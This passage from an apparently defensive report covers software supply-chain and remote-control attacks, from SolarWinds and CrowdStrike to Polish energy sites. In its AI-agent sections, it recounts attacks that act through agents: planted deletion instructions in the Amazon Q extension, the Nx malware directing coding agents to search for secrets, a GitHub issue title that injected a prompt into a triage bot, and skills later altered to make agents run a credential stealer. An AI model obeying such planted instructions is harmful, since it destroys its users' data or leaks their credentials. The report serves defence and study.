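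Orion versions released after June no longer contained the backdoor, so customers who installed the next update removed it without knowing it had been there. SolarWinds warned that updating didn't undo anything the attackers had already done on the server. A customer could be running a clean version while an intruder still had access to its email.

### CrowdStrike's untested content

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, which watches computers for signs of an attack. The program installed on each computer, called the sensor, receives two kinds of update. The first is a new version of the sensor, which goes to CrowdStrike's staff and then to early adopters. Other customers can install the latest version or stay one or two versions behind. The second, which CrowdStrike calls Rapid Response Content, is data rather than program code and describes suspicious behaviour for the sensor to look for. Until July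 2024, CrowdStrike released this content to all customers at once, including those who had chosen to run an older sensor.

At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike released a content update that made Windows crash. The company withdrew it at 05:27, 78 minutes later, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). The fault affected computers that had a recent version of the company's sensor and were online during that time. Vumetric's *CrowdStrike engages external experts, details causes of massive outage* (2024) reports that over 8.5 million computers were affected, an average of about 109,000 for each minute the update was available.

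CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a small error. The definition for this type of content listed 21 fields, but the sensor's code supplied values for only 20. For months this caused no problems, because every piece of content accepted any value in the last field and the sensor never had to look it up. On 19 July, new content required a specific value there. The sensor tried to read the missing twenty-first value, read memory outside the list and crashed. Because the sensor ran in the kernel, the core of the operating system, Windows crashed too.

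Several checks could have caught the mismatch, and each missed it for its own reason:

- The software that built the sensor didn't compare the number of fields with the number of values.
- The automated tests used 12 cases, all of which accepted any value in the last field.
- The program that checked new content assumed that the sensor would supply 21 values.
- The sensor didn't check the length of the list before reading from it.

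CrowdStrike also cited past successes among its reasons for releasing the new content. Four earlier pieces of the same type had worked without trouble between March and April. They were weak evidence, since none of them had used the broken field. An operator of AI agents could make the same mistake by treating a long run of harmless settings changes as proof that the next one is safe.

Withdrawing the content protected computers that hadn't yet received it but didn't fix those already crashing. Many of those couldn't run long enough to fetch the corrected file, so technicians often had to repair them one at a time. By the evening of 29 July, ten days after the release, about 99% of sensors were back online compared with the week before the fault. An update can break a machine in seconds and may leave it unable to receive a fix through the same channel, so operators need a way to reach their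 machines that doesn't depend on the broken software.

CrowdStrike then corrected the mismatch, added the missing checks and extended its tests. It also began releasing new content to a small group of computers first, then to progressively larger groups, pausing at each step to watch for problems. Customers can now choose when and where content arrives. The correction, checks and tests prevent faults like this one, but staged release also limits the damage from faults that nobody has thought of. If the company had sent the July content to 1% of the affected computers and stopped when they crashed, about 85,000 would have failed instead of 8.5 million.

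CrowdStrike skipped this step so that it could respond quickly when attackers changed their methods, and it designed the content channel to do this without new program code. Its engineers treated data as less risky than code, although a sensor that reads bad data in the kernel can crash the whole computer. Operators of agent fleets could make the same mistake by holding their agent software at a tested version while new settings arrive every hour, even though settings can change what an agent does just as much as new software can.

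### Why customers accepted the updates

In all four cases, customers who followed ordinary security advice were exposed. They had bought software from a legitimate supplier and kept it up to date. People and programs accepted an update because of where it came from, and few could independently judge what it would do.

Official advice reinforced this habit. In a 2014 advisory, CISA warned industrial companies that attackers had altered suppliers' installers, and then told them to "always keep your patch levels up to date". It also suggested that suppliers sign their code or publish a checksum, a short number that is calculated from a file and changes if anyone alters the file. A customer who compared the downloaded installer's checksum with the published one could have detected Havex, unless the attackers had also replaced the checksum on the same website.

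By 2022 the advice was more cautious. CISA's *Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures of Indicted State-Sponsored Russian Cyber Actors*, written with the FBI and the US Department of Energy, tells industrial operators to update all software but to test every patch on separate equipment before installing it. A large electricity company with spare equipment can do both, but a small waterworks may have no test equipment and nobody with time to use it, so it has to choose between installing patches untested and not installing them.

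Testing also works better against accidents than against attackers. Installing CrowdStrike's July content on an ordinary Windows computer in a test would have exposed the fault almost immediately. But Orion continued to monitor networks as usual with its backdoor, and the altered industrial software also worked, so both would have passed a test that only checked whether the product still did its job.

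### Whether waiting would have helped

Operators who can't test updates can at least wait before installing them and let others find the problems. How much this helps depends on how long a bad version goes unnoticed.

| Case | Time before discovery or withdrawal | Effect of waiting one week |
|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike | 78 minutes | Would have avoided the fault |
| Havex | Between about a week and six weeks, depending on the supplier | Uncertain |
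| NotPetya | 74 days after the first altered file, 6 days after the last | Would have kept out the June file, but not those of April and May |
| SolarWinds | About six to nine months | None |

It is uncertain whether waiting a week would have protected customers from Havex, because the attackers replaced installers that were already on the websites instead of announcing a new version. A customer who delayed the download might have got the altered file as a result. Waiting would have helped only a customer who downloaded the installer, left it unopened for a week and heard about the attack in the meantime.

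Visual Studio Code's two-hour delay for extensions would have been long enough to avoid the CrowdStrike fault, but any such delay relies on someone else testing the update first. If every customer waits two hours, they all discover a crash at the same time. A delay protects a fleet when the vendor gives the update to a small group early, or when researchers examine it before anyone installs it.

The main objection to waiting is that it leaves known flaws open, and NotPetya also shows this risk. Microsoft had fixed the two Windows flaws that NotPetya exploited more than three months before the attack, in March 2017. Companies that promptly installed M.E.Doc's updates let the malware in, and it spread more easily where Windows had not been updated. Prompt Windows updates wouldn't have stopped it completely, because it could also use stolen passwords to move between computers. In 2025 and 2026,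 attackers have often begun using a flaw within days of its disclosure, and sometimes before a fix exists, so a week's delay that seemed prudent in 2017 can now leave systems exposed during the most dangerous period.

A rough calculation shows that the value of waiting a day before installing updates can depend on how far an attack spreads. Suppose a fleet of 10,000 agents receives 50 updates a year, one update in 10,000 is harmful, and people discover half of the harmful ones within a day. Waiting a day then prevents a harmful update in 0.25% of years and saves 25 agents a year on average. Suppose also that five of the 50 updates fix flaws that attackers are ready to use, and that each day without such a fix carries a 0.1% chance of an attack. The delay then causes an extra attack in 0.5% of years, twice as often as it prevents a harmful update. If each attack reaches only 100 agents, the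 delay exposes an average of half an agent a year to attack and is clearly worthwhile. If each attack reaches the whole fleet, that average rises to 50 agents a year, twice as many as the delay saves.

These numbers are invented, but they show why operators shouldn't apply a single rule to all updates. A flaw that an attacker can reach from the internet and use to spread between machines should be fixed immediately. A new feature, or a fix for a flaw on an isolated machine, can usually wait. The operator can make waiting safer by blocking the vulnerable service until it has tested the update, as long as the agents can work without that service.

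Letting urgent updates skip the usual delay creates a weakness if the vendor decides which ones are urgent. An attacker who controls the update channel can label a malicious release urgent to avoid the delay. Operators should therefore confirm the urgency through a separate source, such as a government advisory or a security team that has independently examined the flaw.

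## Compromised updates to AI agent software

Between July 2025 and November 2026, attackers tampered with releases of six products that AI agents depend on or run beside. Another attacker copied popular skills and altered the copies after people had begun installing them. All of these attackers targeted the ordinary software around the model, which has many more authors than the model itself, and none changed a model's weights.

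### How new code and instructions reach an agent

Agent software relies heavily on packages, which are code that programmers publish for others to reuse. JavaScript programmers get packages from a public registry called npm, and Python programmers use one called PyPI. A project can require one exact version of a package or accept any recent one. If it accepts any recent version, a routine installation may pick up code released a few minutes earlier. Some packages also run commands during installation, so a malicious one can do damage even if the agent never uses it.

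Packages depend on other packages. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) covers 48 open-source projects that companies use to build AI systems. The projects declare 4,664 direct dependencies, and the total rises to 11,508 packages when indirect dependencies are included. Reviewing each package for ten minutes would take about 1,900 hours, roughly a working year, and many of the packages would have changed by then.

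Editor extensions are a second path for compromised code. They update themselves, and some also fetch packages. For example, the extension for Nx, a tool for building and testing software, sometimes runs the newest version of Nx, so a developer can run a new release without choosing to update. Extension marketplaces can also list fake extensions. *Malicious Claude Code Extension Served in Cursor Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026) describes one on the marketplace for the editor Cursor that collected information about the user's computer and tried to open a hidden remote connection.

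Skills are a third way for a compromised update to reach agents. Google tells users of its skills that one command fetches all available updates, and that one editor can update some of its integrations automatically. A skill may also direct the agent to a web page for further instructions, and the page's owner can change them at any time, just as the owner of a remote tool can change the tool's replies.

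Operators normally review only a small part of what their agents rely on. Careful operators check changes to their own code, test new versions of the packages they chose themselves and keep a list of approved extensions. Few can read the thousands of other packages that those packages depend on. Skills get even less attention. According to The Hacker News (2026), people installed most of the skills now in use without any review. Almost nobody rereads the pages that skills link to.

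Sometimes the agent itself chooses the package. In *Your AI agent is only as safe as the packages it downloads* (2026), Mario Vuksan of the security company ReversingLabs describes a coding agent that added a malicious package to a cryptocurrency trading project. The attackers had written the package's documentation to convince AI assistants more than human programmers. ReversingLabs sells software inspection, so it benefits from such warnings, but the case shows that an agent can change its own dependencies between two reviews.

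### The failed deletion instructions in Amazon Q

Amazon Q Developer is a coding assistant that runs as an extension to Visual Studio Code. According to SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025), an intruder submitted a change to the extension's public code repository on 13 July 2025. Four days later, Amazon released a version containing the intruder's instructions for the assistant to delete users' files and cloud resources.

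*Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), by Amazon's cloud business AWS, attributes the compromise to an access token with overly broad permissions. An intruder used the token to add code to the extension's repository, and Amazon's release process automatically included that code in the next version. AWS had released a clean version by 23 July, six days after the compromised one.

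AWS says the code changed nothing in any customer's environment because a syntax error stopped it from running. AWS was less frank at first, saying only that someone had "attempted" an unapproved change when the change had already reached customers. The later account is more convincing, partly because the intruder, who wanted to embarrass Amazon, also said the code couldn't work and claimed to have broken it on purpose. 404 Media, which broke the story in *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent*, judged the risk of deletion to be low.

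NVD's *CVE-2025-8217 Detail*, an entry in the US government's catalogue of software flaws, differs slightly from AWS's account. According to the entry, the code started when a user opened the extension but failed to call the assistant. Such entries often repeat the vendor's description, so this one adds little independent confirmation.

According to these accounts, customers escaped harm because of a programming mistake or because the intruder chose not to cause any. None of them credits a security measure. It is also unclear how many customers were at risk. Users had installed the extension more than 964,000 times since its launch, but that figure covers every version, and AWS gave no number for the compromised version.

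### The Nx attack and its use of coding agents

The Nx attack on 26 August 2025 did far more damage. Nx isn't agent software, but many of its users have a coding agent on the same computer. *S1ngularity*, Strumpflohner's account on behalf of the project, reports that attackers stole the project's npm publishing token and released malicious versions, which remained available for four hours. The malware copied passwords and access tokens from each computer and posted them in public GitHub repositories under the victim's own account. It could also alter the user's startup files so that opening a terminal window shut down the computer.

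*s1ngularity's Aftermath*, by the security company Wiz, reports that more than 1,700 users had secrets leaked. The attackers then used the stolen GitHub tokens to make over 6,700 private repositories public, through at least 480 compromised accounts. They had time because victims were slow to cancel the tokens. Almost 90% still worked more than 24 hours after GitHub had taken down the repositories that exposed them. Wiz contacted over 50 large organisations, and the vast majority hadn't known they were affected.

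The malware also looked for three AI coding tools, from Anthropic, Google and Amazon. If it found one, it ran the tool with instructions to search the computer for sensitive files. About half of the victims had at least one of the tools installed, but the search produced data in under a quarter of cases. Claude refused the task almost a quarter of the time. Google's tool often could not search outside its working folder, and some searches returned only Nx's own harmless files. Wiz found fewer than 100 distinct working secrets in 20,000 files that the attackers obtained this way, compared with more than 2,000 leaked in the attack as a whole.

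The attackers therefore gained little by using the agents. The ordinary part of the malware copied tokens from the places where developers usually keep them, whether or not an agent followed the attackers' instructions. However, the attackers rewrote those instructions during the attack, and both their skill and the agents' abilities may have improved since August 2025.

### Four attacks on agent packages in 2026

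Cline is a coding agent that developers can install from npm. On 17 February 2026, someone used a stolen publishing token to release a new version, which stayed available for about eight hours. OSV's *Unauthorized npm publish of cline@2.3.0 with modified postinstall script* (2026) describes only one change, an added step that installed another agent, OpenClaw, on the user's computer. OpenClaw isn't malicious, and the Cline program itself was unchanged.

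The Hacker News (2026) cites an estimate of roughly 4,000 downloads and reports that Microsoft's researchers saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) relays a blog post that counted each download as a compromised machine. According to that post, the attacker got the token by planting an instruction that an AI bot followed while sorting the project's bug reports. By tricking one agent, the attacker thus gained an update channel to thousands of others.

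Programs, including many agents, use the LiteLLM gateway to send requests to models from different vendors. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that two malicious versions appeared on the PyPI package registry on 24 March 2026 and were available for about 40 minutes before PyPI quarantined them. The malicious versions searched for cloud keys, database passwords and other credentials and sent them to the attackers. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) attributes the attack to a publishing token exposed through Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM used when preparing releases. Because the attackers published with the project's own credentials, checking who had published the package would not have revealed the attack.

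LiteLLM's official container image, which bundles the gateway with everything it needs to run, was unaffected because it uses only preset versions of its packages. Users who installed the LiteLLM package separately and accepted the newest version got the malware. Datadog Security Labs advised defenders to assume that every computer that had installed either malicious version had exposed all its credentials.

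On 17 June 2026, attackers used one maintainer's account to publish malicious versions of more than 140 packages from Mastra, a JavaScript framework for building AI agents. Microsoft (2026) attributes the attack with high confidence to Sapphire Sleet, a North Korean state group that mainly steals cryptocurrency. The malware ran during installation, recorded which cryptocurrency wallets the victim used and copied browsing history. It also let the attackers send further commands to the computer, and on some high-value machines they installed a second backdoor that gave them lasting control. Microsoft doesn't say how many victims there were or how long the packages were available.

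The most recent attack was on Microsoft's Agent Framework, which developers use to build and coordinate agents in Python. Attackers published two malicious versions on PyPI on 17 November 2026, 33 minutes apart. According to The Hacker News' *Attackers Compromise Microsoft's Agent Framework PyPI Package to Steal Cloud Credentials* (2026), the malware ran whenever any Python program started, even one unrelated to the framework. It copied stored credentials and also requested new ones from Microsoft's cloud service, so an operator that replaced only the stored keys would have missed the new ones. PyPI has quarantined both versions, but it is unclear how the attackers gained permission to publish them.

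In at least two of these cases, reading the project's public source code would not have revealed the attack. LiteLLM found no malicious code in its main repository, and Microsoft found no change in Mastra's repository that matched the altered packages. As with SolarWinds, attackers altered the software between the source code and the customer. Microsoft's researchers noticed the Mastra attack because someone had published the new version by hand, whereas an automated process had published earlier ones. A missing record of automated publishing also alerted the maintainers of Nx, although npm still let people install the packages.

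### Skills that changed after gaining users

In June 2026, the security company AIR showed how a skill can change without an update. It published a skill that claimed to design web pages with a Google tool, and got a popular collection of skills to include it. The collection's good reputation on GitHub made the skill look trustworthy. AIR then advertised the skill on Instagram to marketers and designers.

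The skill sent agents to a website that AIR controlled for installation steps, rather than including them. At first the site led to Google's genuine documentation, and every security scanner that AIR tried passed the skill. After people installed the skill, AIR replaced the page with instructions to download and run a script. The script collected the user's email address and did nothing else.

The scanners missed the change because they checked only the skill's files, and only once. The Hacker News also reports that another security company, Trail of Bits, had bypassed several of the same scanners three weeks earlier. Trail of Bits made the more general objection that an attacker can keep adjusting a skill until it passes, while a scanner has to assess whichever version it receives.

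A real attack followed within weeks. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* describes an attacker who copied skills for Paperclip, a popular AI tool, and published the copies under a name similar to the original publisher's. The copies appeared on the marketplace skills.sh on 5 July 2026 and were harmless at first. On 11 July, the attacker added instructions that led agents to download and run a credential-stealing program. These instructions were in a separate setup document, so anyone who read only a skill's main file would have seen nothing wrong.

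The skills stayed on the marketplace for another 22 days. Zenity noticed them late on 1 August, and the hosting companies removed them within 12 hours of its report. Removal from the marketplace didn't delete copies already installed, and TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* notes that users have to remove those themselves.

The same attacker also put versions of the credential stealer in two PyPI packages. Researchers spotted the first in under two hours and the second within an hour. Since the attacker and purpose were the same, the contrast with 22 days for the skills is good evidence that defenders watch skills much less closely than packages. Waiting a day before installing anything new would have kept out the malicious releases of Nx, Cline and LiteLLM, but not these skills.

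### What download counts measure

Zenity found that the skills' installation counters added up to more than 1.7 million, but warned that this is not a count of people and that the number of victims is unknown. The marketplace may have counted many installations six times, once for each skill. On 11 July, the leading skill showed 7,800 installs and six skills together showed 46,600, an average of almost 7,800 each. Most people installing all six at once would explain such similar counts. By August, several individual skills showed nearly 300,000 installs, which is probably closer to the number of times someone installed the collection.

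Even 300,000 installations could come from far fewer users. Companies often test software on temporary computers that start empty, so one company that runs 200 tests a day may download the same package 200 times. Security researchers and automated copying services add more downloads. Public counters can also undercount installations, because a company may download a package once, store it on an internal server and install it on 500 machines.

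An installation also doesn't prove that the harmful part ran. In Zenity's case, some people installed the skills before 11 July, and the attack depended on an agent opening the setup document. Even if malware runs, it may find no credentials, or the attackers may never use the ones it finds.

AIR's figure for its demonstration is about 26,000 agents. According to The Hacker News, AIR counted them through the email addresses that its script sent back. That would be better evidence than a download count, because each address would show that an agent had followed the altered instructions. But skills.sh's *brand-landingpage* (2026), the marketplace's entry for the skill, shows 27,500 installs. If AIR did count agents by email address, about 95% of installations led an agent to run the script, which seems high for a free tool that many people presumably tried once or not at all. AIR may have counted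 installations instead. Antipov's *26 000 ИИ-агентов скачали «полезный инструмент»* (2026) describes the 26,000 as installations in one place and the email addresses as a way of counting agents in another.

AIR also stood to benefit from a large number, because it was about to launch its own managed skill marketplace. But even a few hundred agents would have been enough to expose the weakness.

Estimates for LiteLLM vary even more. InfoQ's *PyPI Supply Chain Attack Compromises LiteLLM, Enabling the Exfiltration of Sensitive Information* (2026) reports just over 40,000 downloads of a compromised version. The package normally gets about 3 million downloads a day, or 83,000 in 40 minutes, so 40,000 is plausible if about half of users had set their software to stay on an older version. Corgea (2026), a security company, summarises a later estimate of roughly 434,000 automated build pipelines,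 over ten times the number of downloads, and more than 2,500 organisations. Internal copies might explain part of the gap, but the estimate describes possible exposure and does not count thefts.

The evidence is best for the Nx compromise because Wiz could examine the leaked data. Nx was installed about 6 million times a week, or about 143,000 times in an average four-hour period. Wiz counted 1,700 affected users. Many installations would have used older versions. The malware also uploaded data only from computers with GitHub's command-line tool, so there may be uncounted victims. Still, a download figure alone could have overstated the confirmed harm by a factor of more than 80.

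### Credential theft and changed instructions

The table sorts the eight cases by the three kinds of loss.

| Case | Time available | Credentials | Loss of service | Agents serving somebody else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q, July 2025 | About 6 days | Not a target | Attempted, failed | Attempted, failed |
| Nx, August 2025 | 4 hours | Stolen from over 1,700 users | Minor, some computers could shut down | Briefly, to search for files |
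| Cline, February 2026 | 8 hours | No known theft | None known | None known |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | About 40 minutes | Targeted, victims not counted | None known | None known |
| Mastra, June 2026 | Not published | Exposed to attackers with remote control | None known | None known |
| AIR demonstration, June 2026 | Not applicable | Email addresses only | None | Yes, for a harmless task |
| Copied skills, July 2026 | 22 days | Targeted, victims not counted | None known | Yes, to run a credential stealer |
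| Agent Framework, November 2026 | Not published | Targeted, victims not counted | None known | None known |

Credential theft was the most common aim. In four cases, attackers built the malware to copy credentials, and in a fifth, Mastra, they gained remote control of computers that held credentials. In three of those five attacks (LiteLLM, Mastra and Agent Framework), the malicious code gave no known instructions to any agent. It ran in the software beneath the model and would have worked just as well on a computer with no AI. The Cline attack fits none of the three categories, because it installed an unwanted program on users' computers but caused no known loss.

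Changed instructions appear in half of the cases, or in three of the seven if AIR's demonstration is left out. In both real attacks where agents obeyed such instructions, the attackers used the agents to steal credentials. Each agent did one short job, and nobody has reported that a fleet kept working for an attacker afterwards. A claim that thousands of agents were hijacked would therefore be unsupported for LiteLLM, Mastra or Agent Framework, and exaggerated for Nx.

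A smaller incident comes closer to lasting misuse. Corbridge's *Update #30* describes a tool that let agents send email and posed as a product of the mail company Postmark. A day after it began attracting users, its developer changed it to send a hidden copy of every message to an outside address. The agents kept working normally while the tool leaked their mail. The account is a brief passage in a practitioner's newsletter and doesn't say how many victims there were, so it shows that such misuse is possible but not how common it is.

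The lack of larger cases reflects attackers' goals more than operators' defenses. Malware that can read a developer's keys can often edit the settings and skills of an agent on the same computer. Thieves have little reason to do so, because stolen keys work at once and don't depend on a model that might refuse. Nagaraj and Lee's warning about past incidents applies here too, because attackers with other aims might choose differently. Some changes to agents' instructions have probably also gone unrecorded, since security tools can detect a credential stealer sending out data more easily than an agent misusing its normal access.

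Attackers can also use stolen credentials to take control of agents later. Those who altered Nx, Cline and LiteLLM used stolen publishing tokens, and those who compromised Mastra took over a maintainer's account. When Wiz published its analysis of the Nx attack, almost 100 of the npm tokens leaked in the first phase still worked, and each might have let somebody publish new versions of another package. Some stolen tokens even let an attacker command running agents directly. An operator that finds a credential stealer on its computers should therefore replace the keys, check whether anyone has used them to publish software, and compare its agents' settings and skills with approved copies.

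## Attacks through central control of equipment, vehicles and robots

Organisations that run thousands of devices usually manage them remotely through a management system, a central program that can restart the devices, change their settings or switch them off. Owners set up their devices to follow this system's commands, so an intruder who gets into it can command all of them, even if every device has the latest updates and no known flaws.

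Kaseya, an American software company, sells a program called VSA, which IT service firms use to manage their clients' computers. On 2 July 2021, a criminal group called REvil exploited flaws in VSA servers and used them to send out ransomware, which scrambles files so that the attackers can demand payment to restore them. Kaseya estimated that the attackers got into fewer than 60 service firms and reached up to 1,500 businesses through them. The Swedish supermarket chain Coop closed hundreds of shops because a supplier managed its tills through VSA, and the tills ran what the VSA servers sent.

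In industry, an intruder who gains central control can cut off electricity or stop a turbine. The damage depends on how well the equipment and the people near it can function without the central system.

### The Ukrainian power cuts of 2015

On 23 December 2015, intruders cut off power to about 225,000 customers of three regional electricity distributors in Ukraine. The most detailed official account is *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* (2016) by ICS-CERT, the US government's response team for industrial control systems. It relies on interviews with staff at six Ukrainian organisations, because the investigators could not examine the technical evidence themselves.

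The intruders came in through the staff's usual remote-access connections, using valid logins that had probably been stolen well in advance. They took over the dispatchers' workstations and opened circuit breakers, the switches that connect and disconnect power lines. The dispatchers could watch this happen on their screens, but their keyboards and mice had stopped working.

*Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by the security training institute SANS and the North American electricity industry's information-sharing centre, E-ISAC, concludes that the intruders caused the power cuts by using the three companies' control systems directly. Early reports had blamed the BlackEnergy malware, which all three companies had found on their networks. According to the analysis, neither BlackEnergy nor KillDisk, a program that erased files at the end of the attack, could have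 caused the cuts.

ICS-CERT recommends letting computers run only approved programs, and says this would have stopped KillDisk. SANS and E-ISAC conclude that it would not have prevented the power cuts, because the intruders opened the breakers with programs the companies had approved. They suggest limiting what each workstation can control. If one workstation could open only the eastern breakers and another only the western ones, an intruder at either would have reached only part of the grid. They expect a determined attacker to respond by sending commands straight to the equipment, so the equipment would also have to check which workstation a command came from.

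The three companies each used a control system from a different vendor, but this gave them little protection. The intruders had probably been inside their networks for more than six months, long enough to learn all three systems. They used each system's ordinary functions, so they didn't need a flaw in any of them. Using different systems makes an attack like this slower to prepare, but it does not stop an attacker who has valid logins and plenty of time.

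Accounts differ on how many substations the intruders disconnected. SANS and E-ISAC give a total of at least 27 across the three companies, but also report that one company, Kyivoblenergo, lost 30 alone. They acknowledge that 27 is probably too low, and ICS-CERT's figure of more than 50 is more plausible.

The intruders also tried to delay the repairs. They wiped computers, scheduled power cuts at some of the companies' own data centres and flooded one call centre with thousands of calls. At some substations they corrupted the software in the converters that carry commands to the equipment. Even the manufacturer could not repair the converters, so the companies had to replace them.

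The companies restored power within six hours by sending engineers to operate the substations by hand, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *CyOTE Case Study Ukraine 2015* (2025). The control systems took much longer to recover, and in March 2016 all three companies were still working under constraints. None of them had a plan for an attack on its control system. ICS-CERT credits the quick recovery to the staff's experience with manual operation and warns that American companies, which rely more on automation, may not recover as easily.

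ICS-CERT also notes that only one of the six organisations monitored its control network as the agency recommends, and that it was not among the three that lost power. That is weak evidence for monitoring, because there was a 50% chance of this result even if monitoring made no difference. A better argument comes from one of the companies that did lose power. The intruders had created accounts there weeks earlier, and anyone checking the list of accounts could have noticed the new ones.

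The public version of the alert, CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, attributes the attack to Russian state hackers. The alert advises companies to plan for a control system that is "actively working counter to the safe operation of the process". Most emergency plans cover only a control system that has stopped working. In 2022, the Russian group Sandworm again reached the control system of a Ukrainian substation and interfered with its circuit breakers, The Record reports.

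### The Viasat modems and the turbines that kept turning

Viasat, an American company, provides internet access in Europe through the KA-SAT satellite. On 24 February 2022, the day Russia invaded Ukraine, an attacker disabled tens of thousands of Viasat customers' modems. Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022) explains that the attacker entered through a misconfigured remote-access device and reached the part of the network that staff used to manage the modems. From there, the attacker sent legitimate management commands that overwrote essential data in the modems' memory. Most of the modems dropped off the network within about 45 minutes.

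Viasat found no sign that the attacker had tampered with the modems' software or used the normal update process, so checking the signature on every update would not have protected a customer. The commands did no electrical damage, and a factory reset could fully restore a modem. But the modems couldn't connect to the network to receive a repair, just as many computers that crashed in the CrowdStrike outage couldn't download the corrected file. Viasat judged that sending new modems was often quicker, and had shipped nearly 30,000 by the end of March.

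The attack reached only one section of the network, which served households and small customers. Another company, Skylogic, ran that section for Viasat. Viasat managed its government customers, aircraft and ships separately, and their service continued. The separation probably limited the damage, although Viasat doesn't say whether the attacker tried to reach the other sections. Inside the affected section, nothing stopped a command meant for one modem from going to all of them.

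The disconnected customers included wind farms with 5,800 turbines. Their manufacturer, ENERCON, said in a statement published by Evwind that the turbines were spread across central Europe and had a combined capacity of 11 gigawatts, though press reports often describe them as German. ENERCON could no longer monitor or reset them remotely, but they kept producing electricity because each turbine's own controller regulates it without outside help. Grid operators also kept control of the turbines and could still reduce their output.

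Without remote monitoring, technicians had to travel to any turbine that developed a fault, and owners had to report problems that ENERCON would normally have seen for itself. According to a later statement in Evwind's *Over 95 per cent of wind turbines back online*, ENERCON had reconnected 1,217 wind farms by 19 April, 54 days after the attack, with service teams working around the clock towards the end. Many farms had no backup link, so ENERCON began assembling kits that would let them switch to the mobile phone network.

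### Poland's wind farms and heating plants

On 29 December 2025, during cold weather and snowstorms, attackers set out to destroy equipment and data at Polish energy companies. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) by CERT Polska, a national computer emergency response team, describes attacks on at least 30 wind and solar farms, a large heating plant and a manufacturer.

The attackers entered each farm's substation through a device that served as both firewall and remote-access gateway, not through a single control centre with access to all the farms. Every device was open to the internet and accepted a password with no second check. CERT Polska says that companies in this industry commonly reuse the same accounts and passwords at many sites, so one stolen password may have given the attackers access to several farms. Investigators could not confirm this because the attackers had erased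 the devices and complete logs could not be recovered. If the farms did share passwords, one compromise could reach several of them even if they shared no management system, and a diagram of their networks would not have shown that risk.

Once inside, the attackers used default passwords to damage the units that report to the grid company and receive its instructions. The grid company could no longer monitor or control the farms remotely. The farms kept generating power because the turbines and solar panels did not need these units to run. CERT Polska cautions that the attackers had enough access that they might also have disrupted generation. It adds that the Polish grid would have remained stable at that time even if all 30 farms had stopped.

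In two cases the attackers also disabled protection relays, which detect electrical faults and isolate them. A substation without its relays may appear to work normally until a fault occurs, so the farms may not have been running safely even though they kept generating power. Attackers have also targeted dedicated safety controllers, as with the TRITON malware in 2017.

Simple precautions made some difference. The attackers couldn't guess the passwords of substation computers whose administrator login differed from the default, and left those computers undamaged. Some of the communication units had a more advanced protection, a check of the digital signature on new software before installation, but nobody had switched it on, and a flaw would have let an attacker bypass it anyway.

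At the large heating plant, which supplies nearly half a million customers, the attackers distributed a file-destroying program through a central management feature of Windows networks that sends settings and tasks to every computer at once. Security software had placed decoy files on the computers, and it raised an alarm when the program began to change them. It stopped the program on more than 100 machines where it was already running. This defence worked because it responded to the program's behaviour, since a check on the sender would have found a genuine administrator's account. The attackers then used another method to overwrite parts of the disks on at least one server.

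A smaller heating plant, which heats the homes of about 50,000 people, fared worse. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* reports that attackers stopped a steam turbine there after getting in from one of the wind farms. The farm's router was on a private mobile network that the grid company used to communicate with equipment at many sites, and the network was set up to let any device on it connect to any other. The attackers found a controller at the heating plant that still had its default password and used it to enter the plant's control network.

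The attackers explored the network from 18 to 25 December. At about seven in the morning on 29 December, they switched the plant's programmable logic controllers to stop mode and locked them with a password, which shut down the turbine and the water treatment system. About half an hour later, while the attackers were still connected, staff began resetting the controllers to factory settings and loading backup copies of the programs. Customers did not lose heat or electricity.

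Maintenance was under way that day, so the plant's operator first assumed that a contractor's engineers had made a mistake. CERT Polska suspected an attack because it already knew about the others. Resetting the controllers shortened the outage but deleted their logs, and the investigation took more than three months. An operator under attack may have to choose between restoring service and preserving evidence, and one that heats homes in December has good reason to restore service first.

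The grid company required equipment at the farms to communicate with it through a simple serial link, which made it harder for an intruder at a farm to reach the company's network. But it set no rules for the routers' administration pages, and its precautions did not protect customers from one another. CERT Polska found the same arrangement at many Polish companies and believes it is widespread abroad. It recommends blocking connections between devices on such networks and trusting a private network no more than the open internet if its users can't check how it is set up.

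Sources disagree about who carried out the attacks. CERT Polska links them to the group that Symantec calls Dragonfly, which was also behind Havex. The security companies ESET and Dragos named a different group with moderate confidence, according to The Hacker News (2026).

### Cars and robots

Most public evidence about machines that move by themselves, or that an outsider could drive, comes from researchers. It shows what an attacker could do, but little about how often anyone tries.

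In the best-known demonstration, in July 2015, the researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took control of a Jeep Cherokee over the internet while a *Wired* journalist was driving it. They cut power to the wheels on a motorway and later disabled the brakes at low speed in a car park. They got in through the car's entertainment unit, which was connected to Sprint's mobile network. Through that network, they could reach similar cars anywhere in the United States. They estimated that as many as 471,000 vehicles were vulnerable, but they took control only of their own test car.

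Fiat Chrysler, which makes Jeeps, recalled 1.4 million vehicles. The cars could not download the fix, so owners had to install it from a USB stick or visit a dealer. A shared channel can also be the quickest place to stop an attack. Sprint blocked the connections within its own network, which protected the cars immediately, without any action by their owners.

The car's design limited what the researchers could do. They could turn the steering wheel only in reverse at low speed, because the software that steers the car during automatic parking ignored commands at higher speeds. A year later, they got around some of these limits with a laptop plugged into the car. A speed limit written in software is weaker than a mechanical one, because an intruder with enough access may be able to change the software or feed it false data.

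In 2025, the researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre reported two weaknesses in robots from the Chinese company Unitree. An older four-legged model, the Go1, came with a preinstalled remote-access service, and anyone with the service's key could reach every robot connected to it. Several newer models, including two humanoids, had a flaw in the Bluetooth connection that owners use to set them up. An attacker had to be within wireless range to exploit this flaw, but a compromised robot could then infect others nearby.

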